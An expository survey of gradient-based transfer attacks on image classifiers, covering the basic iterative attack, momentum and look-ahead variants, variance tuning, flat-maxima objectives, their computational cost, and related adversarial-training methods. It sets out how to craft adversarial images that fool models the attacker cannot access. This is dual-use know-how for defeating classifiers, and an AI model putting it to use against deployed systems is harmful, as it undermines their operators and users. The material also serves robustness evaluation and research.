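# Cheap approximations to the inner optimisation in gradient-based transfer attacks

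## Transfer attacks and the optimisation problem inside them

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label. Neural networks do this well on ordinary photographs, but someone who knows a network's weights can compute a tiny change to the pixels that makes it return a wrong label, often with high confidence. This altered picture is called an adversarial example or adversarial image. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label returned by GoogLeNet, a network for the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, with a shift about as large as the smallest step in an 8-bit pixel value. They also tried to explain why an image made to fool one network often fools others, even when the others have a different architecture or were trained on different data.

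A transfer attack makes an adversarial image using one network and then uses that image to try to fool another. The attacker has full access to the first network, the surrogate model, and makes the image using its gradients. The attack never uses the gradients of the second network, the target model. Transferability is how often such images fool target models as well as the surrogate. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the percentage of test images that a given model misclassifies after the attack. Most of this literature studies untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts as a success. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder.

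The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any single pixel. Without this limit the task would be trivial, since the attacker could paste in a picture of something else. In these attacks ε is usually 16/255, or 16 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. That is about sixteen times the shift in the GoogLeNet demonstration, so the word "imperceptible", which these papers often use, overstates how hard the change is to see.

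### The basic iterative attack

Write x for the clean image, y for its correct label and z for the adversarial image. The loss J(z, y) is a number that grows as the surrogate gives less probability to the correct label; the common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. Write B(x, ε) for the set of all images in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε. The attacker wants to

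maximise J(z, y) over all z in B(x, ε).

One forward and one backward pass through the network, together called a backpropagation, give the gradient g of the loss, with one entry per pixel value. For a small change η to the image, the loss behaves almost like a straight line:

J(z + η, y) ≈ J(z, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

Suppose each ηᵢ may lie anywhere between −α and +α. The terms do not interact, so the attacker can maximise each one separately by setting ηᵢ to +α where gᵢ is positive and to −α where it is negative. The best step under a per-pixel limit is therefore α times the sign of the gradient, and it raises the loss by about α(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). An image of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours has 268,203 entries. Each raises the loss very little, but the increases add up, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues explain the damage such small changes do.

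Their fast gradient sign method takes one step of this kind with α = ε. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), took many smaller steps and recomputed the gradient after each:

zₜ₊₁ = Π[ zₜ + α · sign(∇J(zₜ, y)) ], starting from z₀ = x

The projection Π moves any pixel outside the budget or the valid range of pixel values back to the nearest allowed value. This is the basic iterative attack, which most papers abbreviate as I-FGSM.

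Suppose an attack takes a step of 1.6 levels on three pixels with clean values 100, 50 and 254 and gradient entries +0.03, −0.002 and +0.01. The signs are +, − and +, so the pixels move to 101.6, 48.4 and 255.6. No pixel can exceed 255, so the projection sets the third to 255. The linear estimate of the gain in loss is 1.6 × 0.03 + 1.6 × 0.002 + 1.0 × 0.01, or about 0.06. The second pixel moves as far as the first, although its gradient is fifteen times smaller, because the step uses only the sign of each entry. An approximate gradient therefore gives exactly the right step if its signs are right, even if its magnitudes are badly wrong.

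The usual settings are T = 10 steps of size α = ε/T = 1.6/255. A pixel that moves in the same direction at every step reaches the edge of the budget only on the last step, so the only clipping needed is to the valid pixel range. Longer attacks also need the budget projection. With steps of 2/255, a pixel can reach the limit after eight steps, and some attacks run for hundreds.

### Why success on the surrogate does not carry over

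Taking more steps makes the image much stronger against the surrogate but mostly weaker against other models. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) made images on Inception-v3, a convolutional network, with ε = 16/255. A single step fooled Inception-v3 on 72.3% of images, and ten steps fooled it on 100%. On a different network, Inception-v4, the single-step images succeeded 28.2% of the time and the ten-step images 22.8%. On ResNet-152, a network from another family, the rate fell from 25.3% to 16.2%. When they increased the number of steps from one to ten, the success rate on target models fell gradually.

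Extra optimisation on the surrogate usually reduces transfer, but not always. Their results cover twelve pairings of a surrogate with a different, normally trained target, and ten steps did worse than one step in ten of the pairings. In the other two, both with Inception-v3 as the target, ten steps did somewhat better (35.8% against 32.7%, and 37.8% against 32.6%).

Dong and colleagues describe the failure as overfitting. Attacks transfer because different networks learn similar boundaries between classes, but the boundaries are not identical. Around any image there are small regions where one network makes errors specific to it. An attack that takes ten greedy steps can end in such a region, and other networks may not have one in the same place. A single large step is too crude to find these regions, but it also underfits, in Dong and colleagues' terms, and the surrogate still classifies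 more than a quarter of the images correctly.

They also propose an analogy that most later work assumes. Training adjusts a model's weights to perform well on a training set, with the aim of performing well on unseen data. An attack similarly adjusts an image's pixels to fool the surrogate, with the aim of fooling other models too. The pixels correspond to the weights, the surrogate to the training data, and transferability to generalisation. Any method that helps models generalise might therefore help attacks transfer.

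### Flat maxima

Flatness is one such candidate. Since work by Hochreiter in the 1990s, researchers have suspected that a trained model generalises better when its weights sit in a broad, shallow valley of the training loss than when they sit in a narrow one. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method, builds on this by seeking weights whose whole neighbourhood has low loss. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, apply the idea to attacks by explicitly assuming that, of two adversarial images made from the same picture, the one with the smaller worst-case gradient in its neighbourhood tends to transfer better. Attackers want the loss high, so their counterpart to the broad valley is a flat maximum, a region where the loss is high and changes little between neighbouring points.

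A made-up example in one dimension shows the reasoning. At a sharp peak the loss is 9 and falls by 4 for every level one moves away. At a flat peak the loss is 7 and falls by 0.5 per level. The basic attack picks the sharp peak because its loss is higher. If another model has the same loss landscape shifted sideways by two levels, the image from the sharp peak has a loss of 1 on that model. Under cross-entropy, this means a probability of 37% for the correct label, quite possibly enough for the model to classify the image correctly. The image from the flat peak has a loss of 6, which means a probability of 0.25% for the correct label.

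The argument for flatness assumes that the target's loss landscape is a displaced copy of the surrogate's. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, draw nearly the same picture and describe the second curve as the surrogate after a slight change to its parameters. But a real target may have a different architecture, and nothing guarantees that its landscape is a shifted copy of the surrogate's. The attacker wants an image that tolerates a change of model, but can only compute whether it tolerates a change of pixels. Flatness helps only to the extent that tolerance to pixel changes indicates tolerance to model changes, and Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, concede that the theory linking the two is underexplored.

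Flatness alone is also useless to an attack, because an untouched photograph that the surrogate classifies with complete confidence usually sits in a very flat region of the loss surface, with a loss close to zero all around it. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) says that this whole family of methods has to preserve the "maximum" as well as the flatness, and that doing both is hard. Researchers are still revising what they mean by flat. Tao, Peng and Wang (2026), in *Prompting Adversarial Transferability via Path Flatness Attack*, measure the loss surface along the path to the lowest nearby point as well as in the region around it.

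### The nested problem and its sign

The most direct way to ask for height and flatness together is to judge an image by its worst neighbour. Let ξ be the radius of a small neighbourhood around the adversarial image z, and let u be any point inside it. The attacker then solves

maximise over z in B(x, ε) the value of [ the minimum over u in B(z, ξ) of J(u, y) ].

The search over z is the outer problem and the search over u is the inner problem. In the example above, with ξ set to two levels, the sharp peak now scores 1 and the flat peak scores 6, so the ranking flips. If the neighbourhood is small enough for the straight-line approximation to hold, the sign argument from the basic attack applies in reverse, and the inner minimum is roughly

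J(z, y) − ξ(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|).

This is the loss minus a penalty for steepness. Its value is low on a low plateau because the loss is small, and on a sharp slope because the penalty is large.

To solve the problem, the attack alternates. It starts at z and takes some number K of steps down the loss, which lead to a weak point u. Then it computes the gradient at u and moves z in that direction:

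inner step: u ← u − γ · sign(∇J(u, y)), kept within B(z, ξ)

outer step: z ← Π[ z + α · sign(∇J(u, y)) ]

Here γ is the inner step size. The point u is only a probe that the target never receives, so it may lie outside the perturbation budget, and only z has to stay inside.

The literature writes this problem with two opposite signs, which causes needless confusion. Qiu and colleagues write a maximum of a minimum of J, as above. Qin and colleagues, whose attack is called RAP, write a minimum of a maximum of a loss L that the attacker wants to be low. For an untargeted attack, L is −J. The maximum of −J over a neighbourhood equals minus the minimum of J over it, and the same point u attains both, so minimising J in the inner problem is the same as maximising L. Stepping up L and stepping down J therefore produce the same image, and a "flat minimum" of L is a flat maximum of J. In a targeted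 attack, L is the loss towards the label the attacker wants, and J again stands for −L. From here on, J is high when the attack is strong, so the outer search maximises J and the inner search minimises it.

### What the inner search costs

Many attacks examine several neighbours at each step. They draw N random points around z, run a separate inner search from each, and average the N gradients at the end points to decide how to move z. The average is steadier than any single gradient, but the bill grows quickly. Each point needs K gradients for its inner steps and one more at the place where the search ends. With N points in each of T outer steps, one adversarial image takes about

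T × N × (K + 1) backpropagations.

With T = 10 and N = 20 the formula gives:

| Inner steps K | Gradients per sampled point | Backpropagations per image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random neighbours, no search) | 1 | 200 |
| 1 | 2 | 400 |
| 10 | 11 | 2,200 |

The basic attack, with one point and no inner search, needs 10 gradient computations. In their comparison, Qiu and colleagues count 200 for several attacks that only sample neighbours, and 400 for the method of Ge and colleagues, which computes two gradients per sampled point. The formula is approximate because some attacks skip the inner search in the early steps.

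Running time depends on how many backpropagations must run in sequence, as well as on the total count. The N points are independent, so a graphics processor with enough memory can process them together. The K inner steps must run in sequence because each uses the gradient from the one before. Going from K = 0 to K = 10 therefore multiplies the count by eleven and can increase the running time by a similar factor on any hardware. A single inner step doubles both. An attack can avoid that doubling by estimating the direction of the inner step from gradients it has already computed.

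### The test bed, and why defenders use it

Most results in this field come from one narrow experimental setup. Since the 2017 NIPS (now NeurIPS) competition on adversarial attacks and defences, researchers have used 1,000 of its images, each 299 × 299 pixels and "ImageNet-compatible", meaning that classifiers trained on ImageNet can label them. The standard settings are ε = 16/255, T = 10 and α = 1.6/255. The surrogates are typically Inception and ResNet networks, and the targets are others of those kinds plus a few networks with defences. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) still reports its main results on the same type of dataset.

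Shared settings only partly make papers comparable. Dong and colleagues selected their own 1,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, keeping only images that all their models classified correctly, so their percentages are not exactly comparable with later ones. The sample is also modest. At a success rate of 90%, the random choice of 1,000 images gives a standard error of roughly one percentage point. The "±" figures that Qiu and colleagues report, often below half a point, cover variation over ten random runs of an attack but not this sampling error. Comparing two attacks on the same images is more reliable than the standard error suggests, but a lead of half a point is still weak evidence that one attack is better.

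Defenders run these attacks because a failed attack proves very little. An attack's success rate within a budget is a lower bound on how vulnerable a model is, so a weak attack makes the model look safer than it is. For example, Dong and colleagues tested a version of Inception-v3 hardened by ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial images from several other models to the training data. Images from the basic attack on the ordinary Inception-v3 fooled it 7.5% of the time, which would have suggested that the model was nearly safe. Seven years later, Qiu and colleagues fooled it 71.1% of the time with the same surrogate, budget and number of steps, but on a different set of images.

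Attacking a model through its own gradients can also overstate its robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on adversarial images, then tested it on new ones. Its error rate was 17.9% on images made with its own gradients and 19.6% on images transferred from the undefended version. The gap is small, but it shows that direct access to a model does not always give the harsher test.

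The available computing power limits this testing. One pass over the 1,000 images takes 200,000 backpropagations at K = 0 and 2.2 million at K = 10. A careful evaluation repeats the pass for several surrogates and random seeds, and does so again whenever the defence changes.

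## Carrying gradients from one step to the next, 2018 to 2021

The basic iterative attack computes a gradient at each step and discards it after taking the step. A series of attacks published between 2018 and 2021 kept the gradients and reused them at later steps. A reused gradient is called stale because it describes the loss at a point the image has since left. The designers of these attacks mostly borrowed from methods for training neural networks. None of the attacks searches for the worst nearby point, but the later approximations to that inner problem also store and reuse gradients.

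To compare the rules, suppose an image has only two pixels, and let a and b be their changes from the clean values, in levels. Each step moves a pixel by one level. The loss starts at 0 and rises by 2 per level of a. It also rises by 2 per level of b, except between b = 0.8 and b = 1.2, where it falls by 1 per level. This dip represents a quirk of the surrogate that a target model probably lacks.

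At the clean image, the gradient is (2, 2). No attack has stored anything yet, so they all move to (1, 1). Pixel b is now inside the dip, and the gradient there is (2, −1). The basic attack follows the signs to (2, 0), undoing its first step on b, which is a mistake on a model without the dip.

### Momentum

Dong and colleagues' attack, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), stores a running sum m of past gradients and moves by the sign of the sum:

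mₜ₊₁ = μmₜ + ∇J(zₜ, y) / ‖∇J(zₜ, y)‖₁

zₜ₊₁ = Π[ zₜ + α · sign(mₜ₊₁) ], starting from m₀ = 0

‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries. Dong and colleagues divide by it because the size of the gradient varies a lot between steps. Under cross-entropy, the gradient is close to zero while the surrogate classifies the image correctly with high confidence, and it grows as the attack succeeds. Without the division, the late gradients would outweigh the early ones. The attack still computes one new gradient per step, at the current image, and uses the same 10 backpropagations as the basic attack.

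The decay factor μ sets how fast old gradients fade. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 and found the best transfer at about 1. At that value the momentum is an unweighted sum of all the gradients so far, so by the tenth step nine of the ten terms are left over from earlier steps.

In the example, the first normalised gradient is (0.5, 0.5) and the second is (0.67, −0.33), which add up to (1.17, 0.17). The entry for b is still slightly positive, so MI-FGSM moves to (2, 2) and leaves the dip. If the loss in the dip fell by more than 2 per level, the second gradient would outweigh the first for b, and MI-FGSM would turn back as well.

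With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, momentum raised the success rate on Inception-v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%, and on ResNet-152 from 16.2% to 35.6%. As the number of steps increased from one to ten, success on target models stayed high with momentum but fell with the basic attack. Momentum does not remove all overfitting, since *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) still finds it in MI-FGSM when tracking the loss over the iterations.

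Dong and colleagues attribute the gain to steadier directions. They measured the cosine similarity between successive perturbations, which is 1 when two point the same way, and found it higher with momentum. They argue that a steady path is less likely to get caught in the small regions where only the surrogate makes errors. Another explanation they mention is that steady steps produce larger perturbations. A pixel that moves up ten times ends 16 levels from its clean value, while one that moves up six times and down four ends only 3.2 levels away. Momentum may therefore help partly by using more of the allowed perturbation. Size can't fully explain the gain, however, because the single-step attack moves almost every pixel the full 16 levels and reached only 28.2% on Inception-v4.

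### Looking ahead along the momentum

In MI-FGSM the stored gradients affect the step but not the place where the attack computes the next gradient. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, changed that. Their NI-FGSM adapts a method that Yurii Nesterov published in 1983, which speeds up ordinary optimisation by moving along the momentum before computing the gradient. The attack stores the same sum m but computes the new gradient at a look-ahead point w:

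wₜ = zₜ + αμmₜ

mₜ₊₁ = μmₜ + ∇J(wₜ, y) / ‖∇J(wₜ, y)‖₁

The image itself then moves from zₜ, as in MI-FGSM. The gradient from further along the path is meant to correct the momentum before the image reaches that point.

After one step of the example, the momentum is (0.5, 0.5), so the look-ahead point is (1.5, 1.5). This point lies beyond the dip, and the gradient there is (2, 2). The momentum becomes (1, 1) and the image moves to (2, 2). NI-FGSM therefore never computes the misleading gradient that MI-FGSM needed its momentum to overcome. The example could as easily have favoured MI-FGSM. If the dip had been between 1.4 and 1.6, NI-FGSM would have computed its gradient inside the dip and MI-FGSM would not.

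Nesterov's method looks ahead to the point where the momentum alone would carry the variable, but NI-FGSM's look-ahead misses that point because the actual step uses only the sign of the momentum and moves every pixel by the full α. The example shows the mismatch (the look-ahead goes to 1.5, the image to 2), and the printed formula makes it far larger in a full-size image. The absolute values of each normalised gradient's 268,203 entries sum to 1, so even before the last step, when the momentum has accumulated nine gradients, αμm shifts an average pixel by less than a ten-thousandth of a level. A shift that small could hardly change a success rate by several points. The experiments probably used a larger scale, for example by dividing by the mean absolute entry instead of the sum. MI-FGSM avoids the problem because it uses only the sign of its momentum, which a constant factor does not change.

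Lin and colleagues report a success rate of 52.6% for NI-FGSM on Inception-v4 with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, against 20.7% for the basic attack on the same images. NI-FGSM also did better than MI-FGSM when they ran both for the same number of steps, between 4 and 16. Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, later ran both attacks from four surrogates. On normally trained targets, NI-FGSM did better in 11 of the 12 pairings, by up to about eight percentage points. On three networks trained with ensemble adversarial training, it did worse in 9 of 12, mostly by around a point. Looking ahead along the momentum seems to help only against targets that resemble the surrogate.

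### Looking along the previous gradient

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, asked whether the momentum is the best direction in which to look. Their PI-FGSM (for "pre-gradient guided") keeps the momentum for the step and separately stores the last gradient h, which it uses to place the look-ahead point:

wₜ = zₜ + αhₜ₋₁, where hₜ = ∇J(wₜ, y)

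The momentum and the image then update as before. In the example, the stored gradient is (2, 2), the look-ahead point is (3, 3) and the gradient there is again (2, 2), so the image moves to (2, 2). The look-ahead directions of NI-FGSM and PI-FGSM are the same at the second step, because the momentum holds only one gradient by then, but they can differ from the third step on.

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the success rates on Inception-v4 were 44.5% for MI-FGSM, 51.9% for NI-FGSM and 60.2% for PI-FGSM. All three compute one gradient per step. Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that the momentum contains too much old information to be a precise guide to the current surroundings. That may well be right, but NI-FGSM and PI-FGSM also look ahead by different distances, because the momentum grows as gradients accumulate and a single gradient does not. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate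 the effect of old information.

The same group then sampled several points along the line. EMI-FGSM ("enhanced momentum") stores the previous average gradient h̄ and computes

wₜ,ᵢ = zₜ + cᵢh̄ₜ₋₁ for i = 1, …, N

h̄ₜ = the average of ∇J(wₜ,ᵢ, y) over the N points

EMI-FGSM normalises the average h̄ₜ and adds it to the momentum. By default N is 11 and the coefficients cᵢ are evenly spaced from −7 to 7, so five points lie ahead of the current image, five lie behind it and one is the image itself. The points lie on a line through the image and are, on balance, no further up the loss than down. At the first step h̄ is zero, so all eleven points coincide with the clean image.

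The example needs only three coefficients, −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The second step then samples (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and only the middle point is in the dip. The average gradient is (2, 1), the momentum becomes (1.17, 0.83) and the image moves to (2, 2).

EMI-FGSM reached 72.7% on Inception-v4 and 20.3% on a hardened Inception-v3, where PI-FGSM had reached 14.9%. It needs 110 gradients per image instead of 10. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested several variants to find out what the extra gradients contribute:

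- When they sampled along the momentum instead of the previous gradient, transfer was considerably lower.
- When they sampled at random around the image, it was considerably lower on normally trained models but slightly higher on hardened ones.
- Transfer improved as the interval for the coefficients widened to ±3, stayed level up to ±7 and then declined a little.
- It rose quickly with the number of points up to 11 and slowly after that.

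The spacing of the points made little difference. Even, uniform random and Gaussian spacing gave 74.4%, 74.7% and 73.0% on Inception-v4, a range of 1.7 percentage points. Even spacing is the default, and the main comparison reports 72.7% for it, so two results for the same settings also differ by 1.7 percentage points.

### Variance tuning

Wang and He's attack looks around the image in all directions. At each step it computes gradients at N random neighbours as well as at the image, and stores the difference between the neighbours' average and the image's own gradient. It adds that difference, v, to the gradient at the next step. Writing A(zₜ) for the average gradient of the neighbours, the rule is

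mₜ₊₁ = μmₜ + (∇J(zₜ, y) + vₜ) / ‖∇J(zₜ, y) + vₜ‖₁

vₜ₊₁ = A(zₜ) − ∇J(zₜ, y), starting from v₀ = 0

They call v the "gradient variance", which is confusing because v is a difference between two vectors and its entries can be negative. VMI-FGSM is built on MI-FGSM, and VNI-FGSM is built on NI-FGSM, which uses the look-ahead gradient instead of the plain gradient.

The correction is stale because the attack measures it at one image and applies it at the next. At step t, the attack adds A(zₜ₋₁) − ∇J(zₜ₋₁, y), which describes only how unusual the gradient was at the previous image.

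The example shows how a correction stored from the previous step can push the gradient in the wrong direction. If four neighbours differ from the clean image in pixel b by −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, three of them have a slope of 2 in b, and the fourth falls in the dip with a slope of −1. The average is 1.25, so the stored correction for b is 1.25 − 2 = −0.75. At the second step the image is in the dip itself, and the correction changes its slope from −1 to −1.75. A fresh correction would have used neighbours of (1, 1), all of them outside the dip, and would have raised the slope from −1 to 2. With the stored correction, the momentum becomes (1.03, 0.03), and VMI-FGSM only just moves to (2, 2). VNI-FGSM applies the same correction to the gradient from (1.5, 1.5), gets a momentum of (1.12, 0.88) and moves to (2, 2) by a wider margin.

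The rule nevertheless makes more sense over several steps. Leave out the normalisation, set μ to 1, and write gₜ for the gradient at zₜ and Aₜ for the average around it. The momentum at step t is then

g₀ + (g₁ + A₀ − g₀) + (g₂ + A₁ − g₁) + … + (gₜ + Aₜ₋₁ − gₜ₋₁) = A₀ + A₁ + … + Aₜ₋₁ + gₜ

At each step, the attack adds a correction to the current gradient. This correction cancels the previous gradient, which is already in the sum, and replaces it with its neighbourhood average. Only the newest gradient remains uncorrected. With normalisation the cancellation is no longer exact, because the attack divides the combined gradient and correction by a different number at each step.

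Delaying the correction by one step saves no computation. VMI-FGSM has to compute the neighbours' gradients anyway, and could use them immediately without computing any more. With the default 20 neighbours, it needs 210 gradients per image, and as written it never uses the 20 neighbours' gradients from the final step. A fresh correction would simplify the attack, because gₜ + (Aₜ − gₜ) is just Aₜ, the average over the neighbours. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a survey and benchmark, prints the rule in this fresh form, with the correction taken at the current image. Implementing that formula literally gives plain neighbourhood averaging with momentum.

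For attacks transferred from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, variance tuning raised the success rate of MI-FGSM from 43.6% to 71.7% and that of NI-FGSM from 51.7% to 76.5%. Unlike the look-ahead, variance tuning also clearly helps against hardened models. On a hardened Inception-v3, it raised the success rate of MI-FGSM from 13.1% to 32.8% and that of NI-FGSM from 13.5% to 35.0%.

Wang and He draw each neighbour from within 1.5 times the perturbation budget ε, or 24 levels per pixel. That radius gave the best transfer to normally trained models, and success on hardened models was still rising at that radius. The image moves by at most 1.6 levels per step, so the neighbourhood's average gradient probably changes little between steps, and most of the error from using the previous step's correction would come from the image's own gradient. Wang and He varied the radius and the number of neighbours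 but always used the previous step's correction, so their results don't show whether one computed at the current step would transfer better or worse.

Part of the gain from variance tuning overlaps with the gain from other techniques. Wang and He also combined their attack with random resizing, shifting and rescaling of the image before computing each gradient. MI-FGSM with those transformations already reached 85.4% on Inception-v4, and variance tuning added only 3.2 points, but it added 14.5 points on the hardened Inception-v3.

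### Two roles for a past gradient

All six attacks put past gradients into the sum that decides the step. Most of them also use stored or sampled gradients in some other way:

| Attack | Kept from earlier steps | Where it computes new gradients | Momentum entry for b after two steps of the example | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | Current image | 0.17 | 10 |
| NI-FGSM | Momentum | Ahead, along the momentum | 1.00 | 10 |
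| PI-FGSM | Momentum, last gradient | Ahead, along the last gradient | 1.00 | 10 |
| EMI-FGSM | Momentum, last average gradient | 11 points along that gradient, on both sides | 0.83 | 110 |
| VMI-FGSM | Momentum, correction | Current image and 20 random neighbours | 0.03 | 210 |
| VNI-FGSM | Momentum, correction | Ahead, along the momentum, and 20 random neighbours | 0.88 | 210 |

The entries for b depend on where the dip happens to lie and do not predict which attack transfers best.

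The literature usually calls these methods "gradient stabilisation", as Qiu and colleagues do and as *Season* (2026) still does. That label fits the smoothing of the outer step but leaves out the other use of past gradients, which is to determine where the attack computes the next one. Comparing MI-FGSM with PI-FGSM separates the two uses fairly cleanly, because both compute ten gradients and smooth the step with the same kind of sum, and they differ only in where they compute the gradients. That difference alone added 15.7 points on Inception-v4, but only 1.5 on the hardened Inception-v3.

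The two roles also seem to favour gradients of different ages, older ones for smoothing and recent ones for choosing the next point. Smoothing works best with a decay factor that keeps all earlier gradients at full weight. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information*, also found that gradients from near the clean image transfer especially well. They ran extra rounds of attack there and used the accumulated gradients as the starting momentum. One extra round improved transfer significantly, and more than about five added little. For choosing the next point, the most recent gradient did better than the accumulated sum in both of Wang, Lin and colleagues' comparisons, though the reservation about distance applies to each.

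The 2026 benchmark supports the broad ranking but not the size of every gain. Its first author, Xiaosen Wang, is also the first author of the papers that introduced EMI-FGSM and variance tuning, so it is not an independent check. Wang, Ge and colleagues reran several of the attacks from a ResNet-50 surrogate and averaged the success rates over thirteen models, including the surrogate. The basic attack scored 27.7%, MI-FGSM 38.3%, NI-FGSM 40.0%, VMI-FGSM 52.7% and EMI-FGSM 54.7%. The look-ahead in NI-FGSM added 8.6 points on VGG-16, a convolutional network like the surrogate, but only 0.9 on ViT, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. EMI-FGSM scored higher than VMI-FGSM on VGG-16 (84.7% to 70.8%) but lower on ViT (25.2% to 31.9%). Random neighbours may be the better choice when the target differs a lot from the surrogate, which would agree with the earlier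 result on hardened models. These averages don't account for computation, and VMI-FGSM computes 21 times as many gradients as MI-FGSM.

The "PI-FGSM" in that benchmark and in *Season* is an unrelated patch-wise attack with the same abbreviation, so its score of 44.7% does not measure how well the look-ahead version performs. The rules are still used as components. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) adds adaptive scaling of the perturbation to MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM, VMI-FGSM and EMI-FGSM, among others, and reports generally higher success rates than the plain versions.

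NI-FGSM and PI-FGSM both shift the point where they compute the gradient in a direction that recently raised the loss, so the loss is normally higher at the new point. In the example, the loss is 3.4 at (1, 1), 4.8 at NI-FGSM's look-ahead point and 10.8 at PI-FGSM's. An attack that solved the inner problem would shift the point down the loss instead. If it could move each pixel by half a level, it would compute its gradient at (0.5, 0.5), where the loss is 2. Attacks from 2024 on step down the loss by reversing the sign of a stored gradient. Stepping up the loss does help on normally trained targets, although the argument for flat maxima gives no obvious reason why it should.

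## Searching for the worst nearby point, 2019 to 2022

Adversarial training hardens a network by training it on adversarial images, and its designers faced the cost of an inner search before the designers of transfer attacks did. It tries to

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ of J(x + δ, y; θ) ].

Here θ denotes the network's weights, the average runs over the training images, and no entry of the perturbation δ may exceed ε. The inner problem is the attack and the outer problem is the training. The usual inner search is projected gradient descent (PGD), the basic iterative attack with a random starting point. K steps of PGD take K backpropagations and the weight update takes one more, so this training needs about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training.

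### Free adversarial training

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, removed most of this cost by using each backward pass twice. One backward pass can produce the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the pixels together, but PGD training uses only one of them each time. Their "free" training uses both. A network trains on a small group of images at a time, called a minibatch, and for each minibatch the method

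1. computes both gradients at the current weights and perturbation,
2. moves the weights down the loss,
3. moves every pixel up the loss by ε, using the sign of its gradient, and clips the perturbation to the budget.

It repeats these steps m times on the same minibatch. To compensate, it makes m times fewer passes over the training set, so the total number of backpropagations is the same as in ordinary training.

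This involves two approximations. The pixel gradient used to compute each new perturbation is one weight update out of date when the perturbation reaches the network. Each new minibatch also starts from the previous minibatch's perturbation, which was computed for different images.

Despite the approximation, free training worked well on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With m = 8, the network classified 46.8% of test images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 45.8% after seven-step PGD training. Training took 785 minutes instead of 5,418. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, free training had a lower robust accuracy (the percentage of images classified correctly under attack) than two-step PGD training, 31.8% compared with 36.3%, but two-step PGD training took about 3.5 times as long.

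### Single-step training and its collapse

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) cut the inner search to one step. Their method draws a random perturbation within the budget, computes one gradient there, takes one sign step and clips the result. The weight update needs a second backpropagation, so each pass over the training set takes as much computation as two ordinary passes.

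"Fast is better than free" tested whether free training benefits from reusing the previous minibatch's perturbation. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, training with single gradient steps from the clean image gave a robust accuracy of 0.00%. Starting from the previous perturbation gave 42.37%, and starting from random noise gave 44.01%. The previous perturbation was no better than noise, so its benefit came from starting away from the clean image. Any attack that reuses old gradients needs the same comparison with random noise, because moving the starting point can help even if the direction is uninformative.

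A slightly longer step of 1.25ε raised robust accuracy to 46.06%, about the same as the 46.18% that free training reached with the same speed-up techniques. Seven-step PGD training reached 50.69% in the same comparison, but it took 69 minutes, compared with 12 for Wong and colleagues' method. They nonetheless describe their method as just as effective as PGD training.

With a step of 2ε, robust accuracy fell back to 0.00%. In this run and the one that started from the clean image, the network learned to resist single-step attacks but lost all resistance to PGD within a couple of passes over the training set. Wong and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting. Stopping training just before the collapse preserved a robust accuracy of about 39% to 40%.

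Their explanation is that both failed versions move almost every pixel by exactly ε, so the network learns to resist only perturbations of that size. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the perturbations did tend to lie further inside the budget. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) disputes this explanation, because making multi-step training images less diverse did no harm in its experiments (50.64% robust accuracy against 50.48%). It argues instead that a random start shortens the average perturbation, which keeps the straight-line approximation of the loss more accurate.

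A random start doesn't solve the problem. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about the 20th pass over the data to the 70th. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that single-step training with random starts still failed after about 15,000 minibatches, and that a few minibatches of PGD at each collapse restored robustness. One of the remedies in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) chooses the starting perturbation using information saved from earlier passes.

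Catastrophic overfitting happens when the outer optimisation adapts to the weaknesses of the inner search. A transfer attack could fail in the same way, by moving the image to where an approximate inner search misses a nearby point at which the attack is weak. It has much less opportunity to do so, because the surrogate's weights are fixed and the image moves for only ten to a few hundred steps.

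### The one-step solution in sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, applied the nested problem to the weights of a network instead of its input. With w for the weights and L for the training loss, their method, SAM, tries to

minimise over w the value of [ the maximum over e of L(w + e) ], where ‖e‖₂ ≤ ρ.

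‖e‖₂ is the ordinary length of e, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and ρ is the radius of the neighbourhood. SAM solves the inner problem approximately, in one step. Write g for the gradient ∇L(w). For a small e, the first-order Taylor expansion is

L(w + e) ≈ L(w) + g · e, where g · e = g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + gₙeₙ.

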